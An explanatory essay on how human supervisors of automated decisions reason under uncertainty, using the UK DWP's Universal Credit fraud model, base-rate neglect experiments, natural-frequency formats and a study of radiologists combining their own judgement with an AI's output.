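# Human reasoning under uncertainty and the supervision of automated decisions

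## What a human supervisor of an automated decision has to judge

Human supervision of automated decisions means having a person review, approve, correct or monitor what a machine decides. Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare offices use it, mostly to guard against the machine's mistakes, and several laws require it. Supervisors seldom know for certain whether the machine is right in a given case, so checking its decision is itself a judgement under uncertainty. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1960s and have found that people make systematic errors in them.

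### A flagged request for money

A benefits officer opens a request for an advance payment that is marked as a high fraud risk. The officer can pay, decline or ask for more evidence, and other requests are waiting.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system much like this for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, a machine-learning model computes the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who reads the available information and approves or declines them. Unlike in the scene above, the employee sees no mark on these requests. The department mixes the model's referrals with a control group, withholds the risk rating, and does not tell the employee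 that a model picked the case.

An officer who sees the mark has to judge how common fraud is among such requests and how much more often the mark appears on fraudulent requests than on honest ones. If the screen also shows a figure, say 80%, the officer has to judge whether four in five such requests really turn out to be fraudulent. The officer has also read the file and formed an opinion, which may rest on the same facts the model used, and has to decide how far to trust that opinion when the model's result differs. Fraud may be so rare that whole days pass without any, which makes it hard to stay alert. After some hundreds of cases the officer will have a feeling for how good the model is, though nobody reports back on most of the requests that went through. If the model also gives reasons, somebody has to work out whether they are sound.

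Hiding the mark spares DWP's officers some of this, but it also deprives them of any useful information the mark carried. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), rates the model as about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. The department counts a referral as correct when the officer declines the request, so it is measuring the model against the officers' judgement. The officers do not know which cases came from the model, so their trust in it cannot inflate the comparison, but their own mistakes can still distort it. If officers habitually decline some kind of honest request, the department counts those requests as fraud.

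Nobody knows how common the fraud is, either. Schofield (2025), then DWP's most senior official, conceded in a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department has no programme of random checks to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. From its wider fraud statistics, the department estimates that fraud and error together accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in 2024/25, or 0 to 7.5%.

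### Three arrangements

The difficulty of these judgements depends partly on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes cases that fit three arrangements.

In the first, a person decides with advice from a machine. In 2017, police in Durham, in northern England, began using a tool that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

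In some systems, the machine makes the decision and a person can override it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

In other systems, the machine acts on its own and a person monitors it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television show on a phone. Unlike a Polish adviser, who had a named person and a category to consider, the driver had to notice within seconds, after long stretches in which nothing happened, that there was a decision to make.

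*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies people by their causal role in a process. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce its output without them, and "on the loop" if it runs without them but they can step in. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, and argue that a person whose signature is necessary but who signs everything provides no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this classification and distinguishes real-time monitoring, where the person can intervene at once, from periodic review, where the correction comes later. Here, "supervisor" also includes the Durham officer, because the officer faces the same questions about the machine's output as the Polish adviser.

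In DWP's system, an officer decides high-risk requests, while other requests go through automatically unless another control stops them. The officer can therefore approve an honest claimant's request that the model flagged as high-risk, but will rarely see fraud that the model failed to flag, except in the control group.

### Odds, evidence and calibration

A probability can be a frequency. If 40 of 1,000 requests are fraudulent, the probability of fraud is 4%. A probability can also be a degree of belief about one request, which either is or is not fraudulent. Supervisors need both, because records give frequencies but each decision is about a single case.

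The base rate is how common something is in a population, before considering any evidence about a single case, and it differs between populations. DWP also reviews Universal Credit claims already in payment, and is testing a model to select which ones to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) cites a finding by a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, that 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. An officer who moved from reviews to advances and still assumed 21% would begin every case with the wrong base rate.

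Odds express a probability as a ratio of for to against: 4% is 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the model marks 30% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones, the mark has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, joins the two:

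posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. With a base rate of 4%, the mark raises the odds of fraud from 1:24 to 3:24, or 1:8, which is a probability of 11%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 requests, 40 are fraudulent and 12 of those get the mark, while 960 are honest and 96 of those get it. So 12 of the 108 marked requests are fraudulent, or 11%. People who have both the base rate and the mark's accuracy in front of them often guess far higher because they give the base rate too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect.

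The 4% and the 3 are invented for this example, but both are close to DWP's published figures. DWP's factor of three compares shares of fraud rather than odds, but the two ratios are nearly equal when fraud is rare. A mark can also be stronger evidence of fraud for some people than for others. DWP found that the model referred some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, while officers confirmed a smaller share of those referrals. Based on the officers' decisions, a marked request from one of these groups should be less likely to be fraudulent than one from a claimant aged 35 to 44. DWP decided to retrain the model.

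A person or a machine is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which they give an 80% probability are true, and likewise at every other level. If 4% of requests are fraudulent, a model that gives every request a 4% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to open. A supervisor also needs the model to give fraudulent requests higher scores than honest ones. But a model can rank requests in exactly the right order and still mislead a supervisor who treats its scores as probabilities, for instance if only half of the requests it scores at 80% are fraudulent.

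A supervisor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to flag a real case, and a false alarm is a flag on a case that is not real. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the supervisor gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. Waiting for more evidence leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

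Planners sometimes ignore the conditions that affect a reviewer's accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a language model checks the files of the main US food-benefit programme and passes discrepancies to a reviewer. The simulation assumes the reviewer has an 80% chance of correcting each real error, independently of the others. The expected miss rate therefore stays at one in five, however many of the flags are false and however tired the reviewer is. The 80% figure may be reasonable for a budget, but the simulation doesn't test whether people supervise that well.

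### The action threshold

How much evidence should be enough? It depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is fraudulent, and suppose that the choice is between declining and paying. To decline an honest request is a false positive, with cost C_FP. To pay a fraudulent one is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Declining carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and paying one of *p* × C_FN. Declining is the cheaper course when the second quantity exceeds the first, and rearranging gives the rule:

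act when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, but they rarely are. DWP made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25, about £570 each, so we can take £570 as the loss from paying a fraudulent request. If the department judges it three times as bad to turn away an honest claimant who has no other money than to pay a fraudulent one, it sets C_FP at £1,710, and the threshold for declining is 1,710 / 2,280, or 75%. The marked request, at 11%, is far below that.

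Asking for more evidence has its own threshold. If a check takes £30 of staff time and always exposes a fraud, checking an honest request wastes £30. Skipping the check on a fraudulent request loses £570 but saves £30, a net cost of £540. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 30 / 570, or about 5%. An unmarked request falls below this threshold, because its probability of fraud can be no higher than the 4% average. The marked request, at 11%, is above it. So the mark is a good reason to check the request, but an officer who refuses it just because it is marked "high risk" does so on very poor grounds.

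In odds, the rule is to act when the posterior odds exceed C_FP / C_FN, here 3 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 8, the officer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 24. A bank account that also appears on another claim might be enough, if this is more than 24 times as common among fraudulent requests as among honest ones. But the officer can multiply the odds by this ratio only if the account adds information that the mark did not already reflect. If the model had already used the account, the officer would be counting it twice.

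The formula does not specify whose losses to count. EDPS describes Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Many of the employees who were supposed to validate the notices approved them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. An employee in that position had little to lose by approving a false debt and more to lose by working slowly. Their threshold for approving a notice was therefore probably close to zero, and more accurate calculations would not have changed it.

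### What counts as an error

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, began the experimental study of these judgements in the 1960s. A typical experiment used two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red and 30% blue, the other with the colours reversed. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. By Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7, so the four surplus reds make the odds about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically put the probability between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this conservatism, meaning that people moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

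Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shifted research from measuring how far people fall short of Bayes' rule to explaining how they reason instead. Their 1974 paper in *Science*, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people rely on a few mental short cuts, or heuristics. People judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype or how easily examples come to mind, and they estimate quantities by adjusting too little from a starting figure. These heuristics often work well but also produce predictable errors, or biases. The research that followed is known as heuristics and biases.

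"Error" in this work means a departure from a stated norm, usually the rules of probability, not a bad outcome. The officer who checks the 11% request and finds it honest has made no error, even though eight in nine such checks will end that way. The norm has to be stated because people dispute which one applies. Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic of the programme, argued in the 1990s that probability theory, understood as a theory of frequencies, does not apply to single events, so some of the supposed biases violated no rule. A supervisor's norm also includes the costs of the possible outcomes. An officer who pays despite being 60% sure of fraud is wrong if the threshold for withholding payment is 50%, but right if it is 75%.

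### Two standards for supervision

A supervisor can fall short of Bayes' rule and still be useful, so supervision needs its own standards. First, the person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone. Otherwise the check takes money and time without improving decisions, though there may be other reasons to keep it. Second, they should do no worse than the person alone. If an agency's officers decide worse with the machine's help, the agency should switch the machine off. A pair that does better than both the machine alone and the person alone has complementarity. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and rank it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above catching the machine's errors and taking over when it fails.

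Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI scored on average 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) higher than people without it. But the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In decision tasks, that was usually the AI, so the pair generally did worse than the AI alone. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to the results in any one office.

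An earlier review by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found much the same, with people and AI together scoring 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that review, adding the machine produced a gain of 0.46 where the person was the better judge, and adding the person produced a loss of 0.54 where the machine was better. If that pattern holds, supervisors will find it harder to beat the machine as machines improve.

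Most studies cannot show whether a supervisor improves on the machine, because they never test the machine by itself. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* tested the machine alone. DWP's published figures don't show whether its officers improve on the model either. Its factor of three compares cases chosen by the model with cases chosen at random, and officers make the final judgement in both. To measure the officers' contribution, the department would need to establish which requests were fraudulent without relying on the officers' decisions, and that would require the random checks it does not have.

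## Base rates and what an alarm means

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 payment requests, 100 (1%) of which are fraudulent. A model flags 90% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones. A flagged request is then about 15% likely to be fraudulent, although it is tempting to conclude that the figure is about 90%.

The model flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent requests and 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. Of these 585 flags, 90 are correct, or about 15%. This share is the flag's positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A flag is 18 times as common among fraudulent requests as among honest ones, so it raises the odds of fraud from 1:99 to 18:99.

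The flag is good evidence because it makes fraud about fifteen times as probable. But there are so many honest requests that a small error rate among them produces more than five false flags for every true one. In the benefit-advance example, checking a request was worthwhile if the probability of fraud was above about 5%, and refusing it only if the probability was above 75%. By those thresholds, an officer should check every flagged request but refuse none on the flag alone.

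### The same model in different places

The positive predictive value depends on where an office uses the model. The model below flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest requests, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate of fraud | True flags per 10,000 requests | False flags per 10,000 requests | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
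| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one request in 19 is fraudulent.

The last row matters because developers often test models on balanced data, with as many fraudulent cases as honest ones, so that they have enough frauds to measure how many the model catches. On such data, 95% of this model's flags are right. Even if the model still catches 90% of frauds and flags 5% of honest requests when an office starts using it, only 15% of its flags will be right at a base rate of 1%. A supervisor who has read the test report will expect far more of them to be right.

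Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The model classifies 95% of the 10,000 requests correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

Catching more frauds would hardly help either. If the model caught all 100, its positive predictive value would rise only to 17%. To make half of the flags right, the developer would have to cut the share of honest requests that the model flags from 5% to about 0.9%, and a stricter model would probably miss more frauds.

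### Three classic problems

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

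This design works without knowing how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering. The likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so their answers should differ only because of the base rate. The prior odds of a man being an engineer were 70:30 in one group and 30:70 in the other, so the posterior odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4. If the 30:70 group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the other group should have given him 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

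Another man, Dick, was described as married, able, motivated and well liked, none of which indicates his profession. Both groups put him at 50%. But when the question gave no description at all, people correctly answered 30% or 70%. They could use the base rate, but they ignored it once they had a description, even an uninformative one. A supervisor given a thick but uninformative case file may also ignore the base rate.

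Tversky and Kahneman's taxicab problem replaces the description with a witness. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was blue, and tests show that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. The usual answer is 80%, which is the reliability of the witness.

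In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School a medical base-rate problem. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it is that a person with a positive result has the disease. If the test catches every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

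Decades later, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked 61 students and doctors at a Boston hospital the same question for *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). Fewer than a quarter answered correctly. The most common answer was again 95%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

These questions supply the base rate. In practice, doctors usually have to estimate it, and they may get that wrong too. The limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios* describes a US survey of 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants, led by Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland. The respondents overestimated how likely patients were to be ill even before any test. After a positive mammogram, their typical estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, when the evidence supported 3% to 9%.

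### Why people go wrong

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was that people judge by stereotype, a short cut they called representativeness. Their best evidence came from a sketch of a student, Tom W., as orderly, unsociable and fond of science fiction. They asked 114 psychology graduate students to rank nine subjects by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had guessed that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with a third group's judgements of how similar Tom was to the typical student of each subject.

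People may also confuse two probabilities that sound alike. P(flag | fraud) is the probability that a fraudulent request gets a flag, here 90%. P(fraud | flag) is the probability that a flagged request is fraudulent, here 15%. *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) describes a study in which David Eddy asked physicians how likely a patient with a positive breast X-ray was to have cancer. The test detected 79% of cancers, and the right answer was just under 8%, but most of the physicians said about 75%. When Eddy asked how they had reasoned, they said they had assumed that the probability of cancer given a positive result was the same as the probability of a positive result given cancer.

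Ayton and Pascoe count this as representativeness too, because the physicians were judging how typical a positive result was of cancer patients. I would distinguish the two, since they need different remedies.

A clearer label on the screen can correct an officer's confusion between two numbers, but it may help little if the officer thinks the claimant looks like a fraudster.

A third possibility is that people doubt whether the stated base rate applies. Kahneman and Tversky had not picked their descriptions at random, and anyone who suspected this had reason to disregard the 30 and the 70. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank tested the idea in 1988. According to Ayton and Pascoe, they let people inspect ten slips of paper marked "engineer" or "lawyer", then draw one from an urn and read the description on it without seeing the mark. These people used the base rate properly, even for Dick. When the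 experimenters merely stated the base rate, people neglected it again.

Supervisors can have good reason to doubt that a general base rate applies to their cases. A national fraud rate, for example, is the wrong starting point for officers who see only requests that colleagues have already found suspicious. But those officers still need a base rate for the requests they actually see, because ignoring base rates amounts to assuming that half of the requests are fraudulent.

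### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that much of the trouble comes from how experimenters present the numbers. Humans evolved counting events as they encountered them, and percentages are a recent invention. Their example is a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a disease, and eight of those had a particular symptom. So did 95 of the other 990. To judge a new patient with the symptom, the doctor needs only the numbers 8 and 95, which give an 8 in 103 chance of disease. The doctor doesn't have to consider the base rate separately because the counts already include it.

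Such counts from one population are called natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested them on 60 students in Salzburg, using 15 problems that included the taxicab and the mammogram. They scored an answer as correct only if both the number and the written working followed Bayes' rule. Students got 16% of answers right when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies. In a shorter version that gave the total number of positive results directly, they got 28% and 50% right, respectively.

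The written working also shows which mistakes people made. Some answers repeated the hit rate, the equivalent of saying 90% for the fraud flag: 67 of 433 did so with percentages and 36 of 445 with counts. But the most common error overall was only multiplying the base rate by the hit rate. This uses the base rate but leaves out the false alarms, so "base-rate neglect" does not describe every mistake.

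A second experiment tested whether writing "1% of women have breast cancer" instead of "the probability is 1%" would lead to more correct solutions. It did not, with 60 correct solutions for the first wording and 66 for the second. Counts help because they all refer to the same population, while the percentages are calculated separately for women with cancer and women without it.

Natural frequencies help doctors as well. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that only about 10% of doctors' answers were right when they received the information as conditional probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% were right with natural frequencies.

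Later studies found lower scores. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs put the average at 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. An earlier version of the analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), found that natural frequencies made less difference when both versions of a problem came with a diagram. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they had more time than any benefits officer would, taking an average of 73 minutes over the first 15 problems.

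Weber and colleagues studied why so many people fail these problems. They gave 180 university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in counts. Almost half the students converted the counts into probabilities before calculating. In a problem about heroin users, 61% of the students who kept the counts got the right answer, compared with 9% of those who converted them. The students chose their own method, so some of this gap may reflect ability. Still, the result suggests that school had taught many of them to convert the counts, which made the problem harder.

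### Are the errors real?

Critics of heuristics and biases research have argued that the experiments show little wrong with human judgement. They say the tasks are artificial and the researchers compare people with the wrong standard. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, rewrote the Harvard question in frequencies, and 76% of people solved it, while 92% solved the most favourable version.

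The complaint has a precedent. Ayton and Pascoe recount how psychologists spent the 1960s documenting conservatism with bags of poker chips, then gradually decided that the chips were too unlike real evidence for the results to mean much. Ayton and Pascoe expected psychologists to reach the same conclusion about research on base rates.

Still, people do not always reason well about familiar tasks. When Gigerenzer's own group asked people to predict the results of football matches from the half-time scores, participants gave those scores too little weight. Percentages cannot explain every error either, because three in four people still fail with counts. Tversky and Kahneman themselves reported in 1983 that asking for counts reduced a related error, so they hardly believed that people reason equally badly in every format.

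In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argue that most of the dispute is rhetorical. That seems right, since people can reason badly with one presentation of a problem and fairly well with another. The deeper argument about norms hardly matters to a supervisor. Someone who denies that a single request has a probability of fraud can still accept that 90 of 585 flagged requests are fraudulent, and an officer who expects 500 to be fraudulent is mistaken on any theory of probability.

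### When most alarms are false

An officer who checks flagged requests and finds that most are legitimate will learn that the flag is usually wrong. The main risk is then that the officer will ignore the flag, rather than trust it too much.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted people with alarms while they worked on a task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about a quarter of alarms when a quarter were true. The others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

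Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. An officer who checked 15% of flagged requests because 15% of flags are true would check about 90 of the 585, chosen at random, and find about 14 of the 90 frauds among them. The system as a whole would then catch about 14% of frauds, even though the model flags 90% of them. If a 15% chance of fraud justifies a check, it justifies checking every flagged request.

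Response rates in real workplaces are harder to interpret. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of the warnings doctors see when they prescribe. Across these studies, doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate may partly reflect good judgement.

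Frequent false alarms may not always lead people to ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined alerts from five US control centres that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45% were false. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring true ones, and often the controllers had acted before the alert came. They could see the aircraft on radar and judge for themselves. A benefits officer can't judge a case independently until they open the file, so they are more likely to behave like Bliss's participants. Even without an alarm, people are more likely to miss targets that are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

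### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose that people who follow a machine too readily are neglecting base rates. They treat the machine's suggestion as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. A user who accepts the suggestion without considering the prior makes the same mistake as the people who judged Jack.

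If over-reliance is an error of reasoning, a fraud office can look for it in how officers reach their estimates. This is useful because researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong suggestions, and fraud offices often never find out which suggestions were wrong.

Base-rate neglect explains some cases well. An officer who treats fraud and honesty as equally likely will put the chance that a flagged request is fraudulent at 95%, the figure from the balanced test data. But the same officer should also distrust the model when it raises no flag, because they would put the chance of fraud in an unflagged request at about 10%, a hundred times the true figure of 0.1%. Supervisors who over-rely on a machine often stop looking when it raises no alarm, as the Uber safety driver did. Base-rate neglect cannot explain that, or the actions of the Robodebt employees,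 whose targets gave them a reason to approve notices whatever they believed.

The comparison with the original experiments is also loose. Kahneman and Tversky's participants let details about one person outweigh a general statistic. An officer who follows the flag without reading the file instead neglects those details. Mikhaylova and colleagues can count the details as part of the prior, but then "base-rate neglect" covers almost any failure to consider other information.

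They have also designed a display but have not tested it yet. The user first says whether the hypothesis is true and how probable that is. The screen then shows the machine's suggestion with its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and finally calculates the posterior. A slider lets the user see how the result changes with the prior.

This removes the arithmetic, but the result is only as accurate as the prior the user enters. An officer who knows that 1% of requests are fraudulent will get the right answer of 15%. One who reads an ordinary file and enters "honest, 80% sure" has set the prior for fraud at 20%, and the screen will show 82%. If that estimate draws on the same facts as the model, the calculation will also count them twice.

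Asking users for the probability of the outcome seems wiser than asking how confident they feel. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions like theirs were right 55% of the time, and another group that they were right 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, but its predictions were no closer to the base rates. Telling officers that a model is unreliable may likewise make them less sure of its answer without leading them to a better one.

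### What a display should show

A screen that reads "fraud risk: model 90% accurate" invites the officer to confuse the hit rate with the positive predictive value. A better one would use counts from the office's own caseload:

*Of every 1,000 requests here, about 10 are fraudulent. The model flags 9 of those and about 50 honest ones. Of 59 flagged requests, about 9 are fraudulent (15%).*

The last sentence is the most important, because most people cannot reliably work it out from the first two. Those two show where the number comes from and why it would differ elsewhere. If the model gives each request a score as well as a flag, the officer also needs to know how well calibrated the scores are.

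Participants in the experiments gave written answers to textbook problems, so an office can't infer from the results how much such a display would change its officers' decisions. The office could try the display in some teams and compare them with the other teams on how many frauds they find and how many honest claimants they turn away.

The base rate has to be local and recent. A larger share of the model's flags will be right if the office starts sending it only requests that staff already find suspicious, and a smaller share will be right if fraudsters move to another benefit. The office therefore needs to investigate a random sample of requests regularly, including unflagged ones. DWP has no such programme for advances, so it could not fill in the first line of this display with any confidence.

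## Combining a machine's output with one's own evidence

An officer who knows nothing else about a request can use the base rate to judge what a flag means. Most supervisors know more, because they have read the file, looked at the X-ray or interviewed the job seeker. They have to combine their own opinion with the machine's output. How far the output should change their opinion depends on how accurate the machine is and how much of its evidence they have already taken into account.

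### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. After studying the chest X-ray, the radiologist raises this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A machine analyses the same X-ray and also gives odds of 4 to 1.

If the radiologist and the machine relied on exactly the same features of the image, the machine's result adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the machine had analysed something unrelated to the image, such as a blood test, its result would be separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the odds would rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A radiologist who reaches 94% when both used the same image has counted the same evidence twice. If the hospital treats patients when the probability is above 90%, this patient gets a treatment that the evidence does not justify.

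Most real cases lie in between. If half the strength of the machine's evidence is new to the radiologist, the odds double to 8 to 1, or 89%.

An ideal reasoner would ask how probable the machine's output was, given everything the radiologist had already seen, if the patient is ill and if the patient is not:

posterior odds = own odds × P(output | ill, own evidence) / P(output | not ill, own evidence)

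If the radiologist could have predicted the output from the image alone, the two probabilities are equal and the odds do not change. The ratio between them is hard to estimate, because the radiologist would need to know how often the machine agrees with them when they are right and how often when they are wrong. The machine's overall accuracy, which developers publish, is much easier to use, but using it treats the two opinions as independent. Treating opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence is called correlation neglect.

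### Grether's rule

In 1980 the economist David Grether generalised Bayes' rule by adding two exponents, which researchers use to measure how people depart from it:

posterior odds = prior odds^*a* × likelihood ratio^*b*

If *a* and *b* are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. An *a* below 1 pulls the prior towards even odds, which is base-rate neglect, and at zero the prior has no influence. An *a* above 1 exaggerates the prior. People learn too little from the new evidence if *b* is below 1 and too much if it is above 1.

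The classic experiments fit this scheme. In Edwards's poker-chip problem, people typically answer 70% to 80% where Bayes' rule gives 97%, which implies a *b* of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. The average answers to the engineers and lawyers problem imply an *a* of only about 0.12.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to people who receive a machine's prediction. The prior is the person's own opinion of the case, and the likelihood ratio measures the machine's output. They define automation bias as a *b* greater than *a*, and automation neglect as a *b* less than *a*. They compare the two exponents because someone with both at 0.5 gives both sources too little weight but does not favour either. When *a* is close to 1, as it was for the people they studied, automation bias amounts to giving the machine more weight than its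 reliability warrants, and automation neglect to giving it less.

For example, suppose a radiologist puts the odds that a patient is ill at 1 to 4, and a machine's output has a likelihood ratio of 16 after allowing for what the radiologist has seen. The correct combined odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. With *a* at 1, the radiologist reaches even odds if *b* is 0.5, and 16 to 1, or 94%, if *b* is 1.5.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

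In a study first circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues examined how professionals weigh a machine's output against their own evidence. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them old cases from Stanford's hospitals.

The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. In some readings they also saw an AI's probability estimates for various abnormalities, and in some they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The researchers varied the two independently, so some readings came with both and some with neither. For each abnormality, the radiologist set a probability on a slider and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that uses only the image.

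Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, who assessed every case.

In the largest group, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 with each combination of information. This design measures the AI's average effect, but to measure the exponents the researchers needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. So 33 other radiologists read all 60 patients with all four combinations, waiting at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it.

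The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's was more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists had something to gain from the AI. When they could see its output, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

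Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when its estimated probability of an abnormality was close to zero, and worse when that estimate was in the middle of the range. The AI helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed those who would otherwise have been confident, and usually right, that the abnormality was absent.

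Seeing the machine's output can't make people do worse on average if they reason correctly and understand the machine, because they could always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have been making some mistake, and simple distrust does not explain it.

### Why underweighting is safer than double counting

Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the machine cannot by itself make assistance harmful. Someone who weighs their own evidence correctly, allows for any overlap with the machine's, and errs only by underweighting the machine adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but too little. The radiologist who stopped at 50% was still closer to the correct 80% than before. If such a person changes a decision because of the machine, an ideal reasoner would have changed it too.

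Overweighting lacks this protection. If the radiologist starts at odds of 1 to 4 and the machine's output has a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. With *b* at 2, the radiologist gets 9 to 4, or 69%, and may treat a patient they would have correctly left untreated without the machine.

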